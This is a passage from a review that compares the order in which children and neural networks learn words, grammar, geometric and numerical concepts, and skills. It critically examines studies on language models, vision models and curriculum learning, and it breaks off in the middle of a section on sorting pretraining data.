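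A weak correlation could still be useful if a model captured something about children that simpler measures miss. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding the models' learning order to a prediction of the ages at which children learn words. The prediction already included frequency, concreteness and word class, and the addition did not improve it by the criterion the researchers had set in advance. The researchers also trained models on the language environments of individual children and compared them with vocabulary reports for 20 children. This made the models slightly better at telling words a child could say from words she couldn't, but word frequency alone did slightly better. The models' advantage reversed after the researchers accounted for frequency.

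Children's word learning speeds up with age, which may partly explain why frequency matters less to them than to language models. Frank gives the example of a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after a few mentions at the zoo. He models a child's ability as growing with the logarithm of her age, multiplied by an exponent κ. If κ is 1, each exposure to a word counts equally at every age, and if it is higher, later exposures count more. He estimated average values between 10.6 and 13.3 in five datasets covering 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the values were close to 1.

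Suppose a child hears one word half as often as another, and the two are otherwise equally hard to learn. Frank's formula predicts that she will learn the rarer word at 2^(1/κ) times the age at which she learns the more common one. If she learns the common word at 20 months, she will learn the rarer one at 40 months if κ = 1, but at about 21 months if κ = 12. When κ is this high, differences in frequency have little effect on the order in which she learns words, and differences in concreteness or ease of pronunciation can matter more. However, Frank's estimates rely on parents' reports of what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking.

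### Models that learn from pictures and words

A child usually hears "ball" with a ball in view, which may be why concrete words come early. Vision–language models, which learn to match images with text, get some of the same visual context. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) trained models on video frames paired with what people were saying. At intermediate amounts of data, the words that were hard for the models were also hard for children, to a modest extent. But the learning curves had different shapes. Children recognised few of the words at age one, although they had already heard more speech than the models were trained on. They then improved far more steeply than the models did.

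*DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares models with people on their errors as well as their correct answers. In its vocabulary task, a person hears a word such as "swordfish" and chooses one of four pictures, some of which show similar things. The 1,780 participants included children aged 3 to 12 and adults. For each model, the researchers calculated how well each picture matched the word, then compared the model's spread of choices with people's.

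Tan and colleagues tested 32 checkpoints of OpenCLIP, a large vision–language model. Early in training, its choices were most like those of the younger children, and later they were most like those of older children and adults. This is one of the better matches between a model's training and children's development. However, any learner who knows few words will make many errors. Among finished models, too, the less accurate ones resembled younger children. The match may therefore reflect a general improvement in vocabulary, and it doesn't show that OpenCLIP learned particular words, such as "swordfish" and "typewriter", in the order that children do.

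The other tasks gave mixed results. OpenCLIP became more like people on two tests of sentence understanding, but less like adults in judging which objects are similar. On a test of how infants aged 4 to 14 months group objects, an untrained copy of the network scored 0.246, close to the 0.251 that half of the infants scored when compared with the other half. After training, OpenCLIP scored 0.031. With only 73 infants, the test may be too noisy to support any conclusion about development.

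The training data affect these scores. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) reports that models became both more accurate and more human-like on the DevBench tasks when the words in their training data closely matched the pictures. Footage from a child's point of view may be realistic, but people often talk about things outside the frame. A child can follow a parent's gaze or remember what happened a minute ago, while a model trained on single frames can do neither.

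### Whether meaning comes before grammar

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models learn linguistic form or meaning first. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia and OLMo 3 learned morphology, the correct forms of words, before meaning. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues found that small GPT-2 models learned verb meanings before syntax.

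| Study | Skill | Test | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirin Abkenar and colleagues (Pythia) | Morphology | Prefers "I love books" to "I love book" | Starts before 100 million tokens, levels off at 1 to 10 billion |
| | Meaning | A word's embedding is close to its final state | Starts after 1 billion tokens, levels off after 100 billion |
| Padovani and colleagues (speech to children) | Verb meaning | Prefers "You can sit out here" to "You can try out here" | Almost 80% correct after one pass through 10 million tokens |
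| | Syntax | Prefers "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys" to the version with "painters" | Under 60% correct at the same point |

The two tests of meaning measure different things. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measure when a word's embedding stops changing, which can be long after the embedding becomes useful. For instance, if all the embeddings rotated together, each would change, but the similarities between words would stay the same. Papadimitriou and Prince found that these similarities were nearly mature after 10,000 steps, which is about 21 billion tokens in Pythia and well before the embeddings settle. Meaning measured by these similarities may still come after morphology, but by a smaller margin.

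The grammar tests also differ in difficulty. A model needs only a short, common pattern to prefer "books" after "I love", but it has to ignore the noun next to the verb to choose the right subject for "enjoys". Evanson and colleagues' small models failed to do this in harder sentences.

Padovani and colleagues' test of verb meaning also depends partly on grammar. In the example, "try" fits poorly because of both its meaning and the words around it. For models trained on speech to children, shuffling the words within each training sentence lowered accuracy on the verb test by 13 percentage points from 92.9%. Replacing the nouns, adjectives and adverbs that occurred with each verb did less damage. The researchers conclude that the models rely more on word order than on the accompanying words. The comparison is a little unfair, since the replacement changed only about 10% of the words, while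 shuffling could move any of them. But the models evidently used word order to some extent to learn verbs before they had mastered agreement.

The type of text also affects the gap. Verb meaning was ahead of syntax in all four datasets that Padovani and colleagues used, but its lead was largest for speech to children. With written text, syntax began to catch up after about three passes through the data. Conversation between adults fell in between. Sentences in the speech to children averaged 4.6 words, compared with about 20 in the written texts, so they probably gave models fewer chances to learn agreement across a long phrase.

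The two findings are therefore compatible. A model could learn common word forms and suitable verbs early, learn agreement across a phrase later, and finish adjusting its embeddings last. Children use words meaningfully before they master word endings, since a child who says "Yesterday I walk" already knows what walking is. Pythia's sequence looks like the reverse only if a word has no meaning for a model until its embedding stops changing.

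## Children and vision models compared

Researchers can give vision models some of the picture tests they give children, so they can compare the two on shapes, numbers and objects as well as on words. But few studies have followed both over time. Most compare children with a fully trained model, which reveals much less about learning order.

### Finding the odd one out

*Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2026) uses puzzles that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues designed in 2006 to study how an Amazonian people with little schooling understood geometry. Each puzzle shows six images. Five share a geometrical property, such as parallel lines, and the task is to pick the one that lacks it. Each of the 43 puzzles tests a different concept, and guessing would get about 17% of them right.

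Wang and Varma trained the network ResNet-50 to sort 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 categories. After each of the 90 epochs, they tested it on the puzzles, which it had not been trained on. For each image in a puzzle, they recorded the activity of the 2,048 units just before the output. They defined the network's choice as the image whose activity pattern was least like those of the other five.

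The human scores came from *Development of Sensitivity to Geometry in Visual Forms* (Izard and Spelke, 2009). Wang and Varma used data from 400 people aged 6 to 51 and treated two training epochs as one year of age, so 90 epochs covered the 45-year range. On this scale, the network's overall accuracy correlated with people's at 0.50, though people scored much higher.

Izard and Spelke found that performance levels off at about age 12, which corresponds to roughly epoch 14 on this scale. The other 76 epochs are compared with teenagers and adults, who were no longer improving much.

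The results also varied between the seven classes of puzzle. The table adds the scores of younger children, aged three to five, whom Izard and Spelke tested separately. These are averages of the published scores for the individual puzzles.

| Class | Example | Children aged 3–5, % correct | Did the network improve? | Correlation with older group's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean geometry | Straight lines, right angles | 54 | Yes | 0.50 |
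| Topology | Holes, closed outlines | 50 | Yes | −0.05 |
| Geometrical figures | Circles, squares | 45 | Yes | 0.54 |
| Metric properties | Equal distances | 38 | Yes | 0.23 |
| Chiral figures | A shape and its mirror image | 36 | Hardly | −0.01 |
| Transformations | Rotations, reflections | 23 | Hardly | −0.19 |
| Symmetrical figures | Shapes with a mirror axis | 19 | Hardly | −0.03 |

Wang and Varma conclude that the network's development matched people's in the four classes where it improved. But only the correlations for Euclidean geometry and geometrical figures are statistically significant. For topology, the network improved but did not follow the human curve at all. Even a good correlation within one class doesn't show whether that class was learned before another, since any two learners that improve steadily will have similar curves.

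The young children's scores are better but still weak evidence about order. The four classes that the network learned are the four on which these children did best, which would happen by chance one time in 35. But the children scored only two points higher on metric properties than on chiral figures. Each concept also had only one puzzle, so an accidental feature of the images could have made it easy for both the children and the network.

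The network may have trouble with mirror images because, during training, a program flipped the photographs from left to right at random, half the time, and kept the same labels. This trained the network to ignore the difference that the chiral puzzles test. Children have some reason to ignore it too, since a cup is still a cup when it faces the other way. In an experiment that varied one property at a time, Izard and Spelke found that children became sensitive to length first, then angle, and last to the difference between a shape and its mirror image. They also cite evidence that children stop confusing mirror images around the time they learn to read and have to tell "b" from "d".

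Wang and Varma suggest that the concepts the network failed to learn may be innate in people or require teaching. Training the network without the flips would be worthwhile before drawing that conclusion about mirror images.

### A mental number line

People are slower to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and slower for 8 and 9 than for 1 and 2. Psychologists explain this with a mental number line on which larger numbers are closer together. The ratio of the two numbers captures both effects, which become sharper as children grow.

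Wang and Varma showed pictures of one to nine objects to the same network. They assumed that the more similar its activity was for two pictures, the harder the two numbers would be to compare. After the first epoch, the network showed none of the human-like effects. The distance and ratio effects then appeared early and grew stronger, while the size effect stayed weak. The researchers also arranged the network's patterns for the nine numbers along a single line, and this arrangement came to resemble the human one during training.

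The study had no children's scores to compare with these curves, so they match only the general finding that the number line sharpens with age. The network may also have responded partly to the size of the dots. In the pictures used to reconstruct the line, the total black area was constant, so each dot in a nine-dot picture had a ninth the area of a single dot. A network that responded only to dot size could put those pictures in the right order. The effects of distance and ratio were weakest in the two most varied sets of pictures, one of which mixed shapes of different sizes within an image.

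### Learning from children's head cameras

Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is not much like an infant's experience. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children aged about five months to five years.

The model receives one full frame of video and a tenth of the patches from a frame a fraction of a second later. It has to predict the rest of the later frame. The full frame shows what everything looks like, and the patches show how things have moved, so the model has to infer what moves together.

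The model is "zero-shot" because it gets no training on the tests. To find an object's edges, for example, the researchers shift a small patch of the object in the input and see which other parts of the scene move in the model's prediction. To judge depth, they track points between two views of the same scene, like those from the left and right eyes.

Aw and colleagues measured how far each ability had risen from its starting level towards its best score. The table shows the percentage of training needed to reach 50% and 80% of that gain, with 95% intervals in brackets.

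| Ability | Test | 50% of gain | 80% of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | Which of two points is farther away | 3.3 (3.0–3.8) | 4.6 (4.2–15.1) |
| Optical flow | Where each point has moved | 3.6 (3.1–4.5) | 17.4 (5.3–63.6) |
| Intuitive physics | What happens when a hand moves an object | 5.4 (5.3–5.7) | 8.7 (8.4–9.0) |
| Object segmentation | Which parts of a picture form one object | 12.6 (9.2–20.0) | 69.8 or later |

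The full training run is equivalent to about 95 days of a child's waking life. On that scale, the model reaches the 80% mark for depth after about 4 days, for physics after 8, for optical flow after 17 and for segmentation after at least 66.

The intervals do not support that full order. At 80%, the whole interval for physics lies inside those for depth and optical flow, so any of the three could have come first. At 50%, depth and optical flow both come before physics, but their intervals overlap each other. Only segmentation has a clear place, which is last at both thresholds.

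The tests also differ in difficulty. Depth probably appears before optical flow because choosing the farther of two points requires only rough tracking, whereas the flow test requires the predicted position to be within a few pixels. The model's depth judgements depend on flow, so it would be odd if depth really developed first. The physics test is also fairly lenient, because a prediction passes if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame.

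Aw and colleagues warn that such differences partly produce the order, and they do not claim that it matches the order in infants. They offer the timings as predictions to test against research on when infants start to track objects, see depth and understand simple physical events. This comparison will require equivalent tests for children and models. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step by adapting the vision-related measures of the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of tests for young children, into ten tasks for models.

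A match in timing would still be hard to interpret. The researchers supplied the procedure for extracting each ability, so the model never had to learn how to use what it had learned about motion. They suggest that evolution may have given infants similar procedures. If so, an infant's progress could depend on when those procedures mature as well as on what she has seen. The tests also leave out object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, because the model processes only two frames at a time.

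### Comparing networks with brains

Aw and colleagues also compared the model's activity with brain recordings throughout training. The resemblance grew quickly for early visual areas, which handle simpler features, and more slowly for higher areas. But the recordings came from human adults and macaques, so the experiment tracks development only in the model.

In *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained models with people of different ages. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults while the participants looked at 48 pictures of faces, toys, scenes and body parts. For each person and model, they measured which pictures produced similar activity, then compared the people's patterns of similarity with the models'.

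CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, already resembled the eight-year-olds' brain activity, while models trained only on images showed a clear resemblance only at older ages. CLIP still correlated with the eight-year-olds' activity after accounting for a vision-only model with the same architecture, but the remaining correlation was small, at 0.12.

The recordings don't show that children begin with concepts tied to language and develop more purely visual ones later, because meaningful distinctions were still developing too. The brain's separation of pictures by category, and of living from non-living things, roughly doubled in strength between childhood and adulthood. Bersch and colleagues also say they cannot attribute CLIP's advantage to language alone, because its training differed in other ways. Eight-year-olds have been using categories like *face* and *toy* for years,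 so the study cannot show which of these categories children learn first.

### Why a match with a finished network says little about order

The deep and shallow linear networks that learned about the canary, salmon, oak and rose gave identical answers at the end of training, but only the deep network separated animals from plants before it separated the canary from the salmon. Comparing their final answers with a child's would therefore not show which network learned in the same order as the child.

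Children and models can also find the same tasks hard without learning them in the same order. Wang and Varma report that the scores of two fully trained vision transformers had correlations of 0.93 and 0.91 with those of young children across the seven classes of puzzle. These correlations are much higher than ResNet-50's over training, but they are weaker evidence about learning order because Wang and Varma could not find training checkpoints for either transformer. A transformer that ends with a low score on symmetry may have reached that score in its first epoch and never improved.

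A single checkpoint from the middle of training gives slightly more information. If a network and a group of children have passed the same 27 of the 43 puzzles, both probably learned those 27 before the other 16. But the order within each set of puzzles remains unknown, and a skill that either learner gained and then lost would be in the wrong set.

In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) proposed that networks that do not behave like human adults may resemble an earlier stage of development or evolution. They compared over 200 fully trained networks with macaques, US adults and children, and the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia. The three tasks involved choosing the picture that best matched a sample by meaning, by the regularity of its shape, or by a relation between its parts. The networks' choices,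 like the monkeys', differed more from those of human adults as the tasks became more abstract. However, the networks' internal patterns shared some structure with those of every human group.

A network that resembles monkeys on such a task is not necessarily at an early stage. Bittel's *Children and Monkeys Share a Common Understanding of Geometry* describes a later study from the same laboratory, in which baboons, macaques, preschoolers, and Tsimane' and US adults judged geometric shapes in much the same way. Networks also don't become steadily more like human adults as they get larger. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, a 2025 summary of the same project, reports that larger networks sometimes did better with geometry and relations but could be less like people in how they grouped things by meaning.

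Researchers could test the proposal by giving each checkpoint tasks that children master in a known order. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes one such set of tasks. Children first learn to match identical shapes, then to judge whether two shapes are the same, and later to match pairs by whether their shapes are the same or different. A network that followed this order might just be learning easy tasks before hard ones, so it would help to include some tasks that children find easy and networks find hard.

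*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 230 models that handle both images and text, and found that they did worse on abilities that appear early in childhood than on later ones. GPT-4o, for example, scored 53% on object permanence and 97% on tool use, while people scored 88% and 92%.

This looks like the reverse of the children's order, but these are again final scores, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The division into early and late abilities is also questionable. It follows Jean Piaget's stages and puts understanding what others want in the last one, but Mandler points out that five-month-olds already pay attention to the goal of a reach.

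### Shape and texture

The best-known difference between children and vision models is which features they use. When children learn a new name for an object, they tend to extend it to things of the same shape, even if the size, colour or texture differs. Psychologists call this the shape bias. Many image networks rely more on texture than on shape, which is one reason they might learn categories in a different order from children.

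Qiu and Leong compared 24 children with an image network trained from 20 different random starting points. Their results show how much this difference depends on the lesson. Each learner saw six pairs of pictures, with labels for one, three or all six. In some lessons the relevant feature was easy to spot, and in others differences in colour or shape obscured it. The table shows the average scores in per cent.

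| Lesson | Children: size | Children: shape | Network: size | Network: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot, one pair labelled | 69 | 100 | 91 | 53 |
| Easy to spot, all six labelled | 100 | 96 | 90 | 80 |
| Hard to spot, one pair labelled | 56 | 79 | 100 | 60 |
| Hard to spot, all six labelled | 48 | 90 | 100 | 60 |

When the feature was hard to spot, the children did better on shape and the network did better on size, however many labels they received. With a clear feature and full labels, the children no longer did better on shape than on size, and the network's bias toward size shrank to ten points.

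Qiu and Leong designed the lessons to be fair to both learners, but some differences remained. For pairs without labels, the network still received a training signal showing whether the two pictures belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The scoring may also have differed. Qiu and Leong describe the children's score as the number of category members they correctly identified out of six, so a child who chose every picture would get full marks. The network was scored on whether it classified each picture correctly. These differences make the percentages hard to compare directly, but they don't easily explain why the children did better on shape and the network on size.

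A network can acquire a shape bias from suitable examples, so the difference is not fixed. Qiu and Leong cite a 2018 experiment by Reuben Feinman and Brenden Lake, in which simple networks developed the bias after seeing as few as three examples of each of four kinds of object. As in children, the bias appeared before the networks became faster at learning new categories. This match is more informative than a similar final score because it concerns the order of the changes. The experiment also suggests that a network's early reliance on texture may come partly from its training pictures, in which fur or feathers can be enough to identify an animal.

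## How far learning order is shared across networks

If networks learned in very different orders, a match between children and any one network could easily be luck. Evanson and colleagues trained 48 copies of GPT-2 that learned grammar in similar orders, but the copies all had the same design and training text. Other researchers have compared networks that differ in size, design, training text or the order of that text.

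### An implicit curriculum

A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of training data. Developers of language models mostly shuffle their text, so if models still acquire skills in a regular order, that order is an implicit curriculum. Liu and colleagues propose that all language models follow much the same implicit curriculum during pretraining, and that they learn simple skills before the skills built from them.

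They tested this with 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 are composites that chain simple steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Their main comparison covers ten models from four families (Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360), with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They counted a task as learned once a model's accuracy passed 80%.

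Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlations between learning orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The models first learned to copy a string and to work out whom "she" refers to in an easy sentence. They then learned simple operations on letters, followed by word forms such as plurals, and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They learned multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning last, if at all.

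Tasks that a model never learned can inflate the correlations. Liu and colleagues tie all of these tasks at the end of the model's order, so if two models fail the same tasks, their orders match perfectly on those tasks. Twelve of the composites require spelling a word backwards, and the models mostly scored zero on these throughout training. If two models never learned these 12 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, their expected correlation would still be 0.34. If they failed the same 40 tasks and learned the rest in unrelated orders, it would be 0.81, the same as the reported mean. The models must share more than their failures, because the sequence from copying to translation is visible in model after model. But a correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would better measure shared order.

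The evidence that networks learn composites after their parts is also weaker than it looks. Of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, 54 composites appeared no earlier than their parts, 19 appeared before one part and 3 before both. Most cases fit the hypothesis, but the same order would be expected even if learning the parts did nothing to help a model learn the combination. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets the combination right only 72% of the time, so it reaches 80% accuracy on both parts before it does on the combination.

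Some of the exceptions probably come from how the tasks are built. All three composites that appeared before both of their parts involve naming a first letter. The example for the simple first-letter task uses a whole phrase ("the cat went up the tree"), while the composites use single words, so the composites may be easier. Another composite asks the model to reverse a word and then give the first letter of the result. The answer is the last letter of the original word, which a model can find without reversing anything. Liu and colleagues note that the dependencies describe how they designed the tasks and may not match how a model solves them.

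### Why the agreement drops under a relative threshold

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeat the comparison for 36 pairs of models under four definitions of "learned".

| A task counts as learned at | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
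| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Switching from absolute to relative thresholds changes the correlation most for the pair Pythia-1.4B and OLMo2-13B. Their learning orders correlate at 0.72 and 0.67 under the two absolute thresholds, but at less than 0.1 under both relative ones.

Liu and colleagues think the problem is the relative threshold, because it depends on each model's best score. They argue that an absolute threshold marks the point at which a model can carry out the computation, perhaps because it has formed a circuit (a group of connected parts of the network) for the task. On this view, models share the order in which they become able to carry out computations.

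The first half of this explanation seems right, since it also explains why the invented network Red seemed to learn plurals late. Ties probably also contribute. All the tasks a model fails are tied for last under an absolute threshold, but a relative threshold gives a task on which the model peaks at 4% its own date, which is mostly noise.

However, noise can't fully explain the disagreement between models, because some pairs still agree well. The three Pythia models in the appendix, which were trained on the same text in the same order, correlate at 0.75 to 0.87 when the threshold is half of each model's best score. Amber and Crystal, both from LLM360, are the same size, but Crystal's training text contains much more code. Under the same threshold, they correlate at only 0.49, while Amber correlates with the Pythia models at 0.70 to 0.76. The order in which a model learns, measured against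 its own best score, therefore seems to depend quite a lot on its training text.

The thresholds alone cannot show when a circuit forms. Models may share the absolute order simply because some of the tasks are much harder than others for any model trained on text. In that case, the shared order would reflect how difficult the tasks are more than a shared course of development.

### Phases of word prediction

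In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for a shared sequence in how models learn to predict ordinary words. They used 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers and two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention.

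Except at the very start of training, three simple measures together explained at least half of the variation in the model's predictions at every checkpoint, and up to 98% at their peak. The measures were how common a word is, its 5-gram probability (how often it follows the previous four words in a large body of text), and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

Every model went through the same three phases. At first, its predictions relied more and more on how common each word is. Then they relied less on this and more on 5-gram probability, which is how likely a word is given the four words before it. Finally, both influences levelled off. Predictions first matched the frequencies of single words, then of two-word sequences, then of longer ones.

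Michaelov and colleagues trained three network designs (a transformer, Mamba and RWKV) on the same text in the same order, using six random seeds for each. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. From step 80 on, the predictions of all 18 models correlated at 0.93 or more, so the choice among these three designs makes little difference to early word prediction. However, the runs stopped after about two billion tokens, before models learn most of the skills that Liu and colleagues tested.

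The comparison of training texts is less convincing. Some models learned from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and others from the Pile, a larger mixture of web pages, code, scientific abstracts and other sources. But the Pile includes a newer collection of the same kind as OpenWebText. When Michaelov and colleagues used word counts from one text to explain a model trained on the other, the results barely changed. The finding therefore holds with either set of counts, but this also means the two texts have very similar statistics, so the experiment can't show what would happen with very different text.

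Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the decisive cause of the phases. They may be right, but differences in frequency would lead to the same sequence. A word occurs at least as often as any five-word phrase containing it, so a model always gets at least as much practice with the word. As in Wang and colleagues' nested grammar, the simpler pattern also has more support in the training data.

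The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later. The models trained on OpenWebText generally reached the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step covered only about a quarter as many tokens.

### What changes between random seeds

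Two training runs of the same model on the same data can differ because the starting weights and the shuffling of the text are random. To measure how much this matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs including the originals.

Most of the runs developed alike. Probes for parts of speech, sentence structure, names and other properties began to succeed around step 1,000, and their scores had nearly levelled off by step 10,000. Most of the improvement on question-answering tests came between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Probe scores rose and fell similarly in models of different sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 between their curves. As with ResNet-50 and the geometry puzzles, though, similar curves are weak evidence about learning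 order.

Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the original run, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. They suspect the early peak is an artefact of all the runs initially choosing the same wrong answers. Two runs can reach the same score at the same time while having learned partly different things. If this holds for concepts too, the order in which models learn broad skills will be much more predictable than the order in which they learn particular facts.

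Two of the 50 runs, both of the largest model, had sudden jumps in error during training followed by sharp drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues assigned each checkpoint to one of five states using statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread. The normal runs passed through the states in a fixed sequence, while the two outliers left it and later fell back to an earlier state. They began to deviate long before their test scores suffered. But the method could reliably predict a run's final performance only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to give much warning.

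Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the text, so either or both could have caused the differences. The study still shows that an order observed in a single run is usually, but not always, typical of the model.

### Frequency, simplicity and prerequisites

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews several competing explanations for the order in which models learn skills. In one, models learn skills in order of how often the data require them. In others, the order depends on which skills are prerequisites for others. Another possible explanation is simplicity bias.

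All three causes could produce the order that Liu and colleagues found, because copying is common in text, simple, and used by many other skills. As *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) points out, Liu and colleagues only observed ordinary pretraining. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

#### Frequency

Frequency is the easiest cause to isolate, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis did so in their experiment with common and rare digits.

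In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how many dimensions the internal activity of OLMo and Pythia models effectively uses. In both, this number collapsed early in training, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. The models learned short word sequences during the growth phase, and most of their improvement on a set of factual questions came during the later shrinking. The researchers then built a toy model simple enough to analyse. It went through all three phases only if some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold for language models, since a few words are very common and the vocabulary is far larger than the number of internal dimensions. The shared sequence of phases could therefore come from the skewed word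 frequencies common to all natural text.

Some skills depend on how the training data is distributed, not just on how often the skill is useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes an experiment on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. This ability emerged only when the training data both had many rare classes and presented examples of a class in bursts. The review adds that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence about causes, but that researchers seldom make them at a realistic scale because of the cost.

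#### Simplicity

A test of simplicity would give a network equal practice on functions of different complexity. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) comes fairly close. It uses small transformers of six sizes and tasks such as copying a sequence, reversing one and computing its parity (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones). The table shows the training step at which accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for at least three checkpoints.

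| Parameters | Copying | Reversal | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 700 | 700 | 900 |
| 1.8 million | 700 | 600 | 900 |
| 7.4 million | 400 | 400 | 3,700 |
| 25.2 million | 600 | 600 | 2,500 |
| 85 million | 500 | 400 | 600 |
| 151 million | 400 | 400 | 900 |

Parity came last at every size, which fits a preference for simple functions. Changing any one digit flips the answer, so a model can't partly solve the task by attending to a few digits.

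More surprisingly, these networks learned to reverse a sequence at about the same time as they learned to copy one. In Liu and colleagues' study, copying was the first skill to appear, while most of the tasks that required spelling a word backwards stayed at zero. This is presumably partly because ordinary text contains a lot of repetition and very few words spelled backwards. Language models also receive tokens, not letters, so they have to learn how a word is spelled before they can reverse it. Reversing a sequence is not inherently much harder for a transformer than copying it, so reversal's place in the learning order comes from the data and their format.

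#### Prerequisites

The order in which skills appear cannot alone show that one is a prerequisite for another, because that is a causal claim. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, Skill-It, with a stricter definition. Skill A is a prerequisite for skill B if training on A reduces the amount of data a model needs to learn B.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which some models trained on formal derivations, which are step-by-step proofs in symbols, before ordinary pretraining on about 100 billion tokens of language. These models then learned 17 elementary tasks faster and ended with an average accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on language. A model that started with a different kind of symbolic material, labelled "Alg" in the paper, ended at 76.8%, so starting with symbolic material is not enough by itself. The experiment does not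 identify what in the derivations helped. It also does not show that models trained in the usual way need the same preparation, since the language-only model learned much of the material without it.

A more direct test would keep the number of composite examples fixed but remove one of the parts from the rest of the training text. For example, researchers could delete nearly all capitalised words except those in examples of "run" becoming "RUNNING". If the model then learned the composite much later, capitalising would be a prerequisite. If it learned the composite at about the same time as before, the usual order would reflect difficulty or frequency.

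### Reordering the data

If frequency, simplicity and prerequisites determine the order in which a network learns concepts, shuffling or sorting the examples should not change that order much. Reordering the examples could also change what the network knows at the end, whether or not it changes what the network learns first.

#### Images from easy to hard

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, compared the order in which image networks learned pictures across 142 combinations of network design and training method. They counted a picture as learned at the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly. Networks of the same type learned the pictures in similar orders. The orders were less similar between convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are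 neighbours. The design of the network can therefore affect the order even when the data are identical.

The researchers then sorted the pictures by difficulty. Starting with the easy ones or with a random subset left the learning order about the same. Starting with the hard ones made networks learn hard pictures sooner, but this change in order made almost no difference to final accuracy on the standard data sets. Easy-first training did help when they added wrong labels or cut training short, to as few as 352 steps instead of the usual 35,200.

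#### Starting small

The idea that order matters for language learning goes back to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 paper on "the importance of starting small". Elman trained a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a memory of what came before, to predict the next word in an artificial language with nested clauses. The network failed when trained on the full language from the start, but succeeded when simple sentences came first and complex ones were added gradually, or when its memory was short at first and then grew. Many took this as support for the proposal that children learn language well *because* their memories are limited.

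In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported the opposite. Their recurrent networks learned similar languages well without starting small. When Rohde and Plaut made the language more like English, by restricting which nouns and verbs make sense together, simplified input and limited memory made learning worse. One explanation is that those restrictions help a learner connect a verb to a distant subject. In "The dog that the boys saw barks", knowing that dogs bark helps connect "barks" to "dog". A learner that gets the full language can use such hints from the beginning.

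Real speech to children becomes more complex as they grow. Huebner and Willits (2020), in *Order matters*, trained a simple recurrent network on five million words of American English speech to children. When the speech was ordered by the children's ages, the network became better at grouping words by meaning but not by grammatical role. This modestly supports starting small, though perhaps in an odd way, since Elman's argument was about grammar.

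#### Sorting the Pile

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, cut into fixed samples, and changed only the order of the samples. One order was random. The others sorted samples by the typical age at which people learn the words in them, by word frequency, or by the variety of their verbs.

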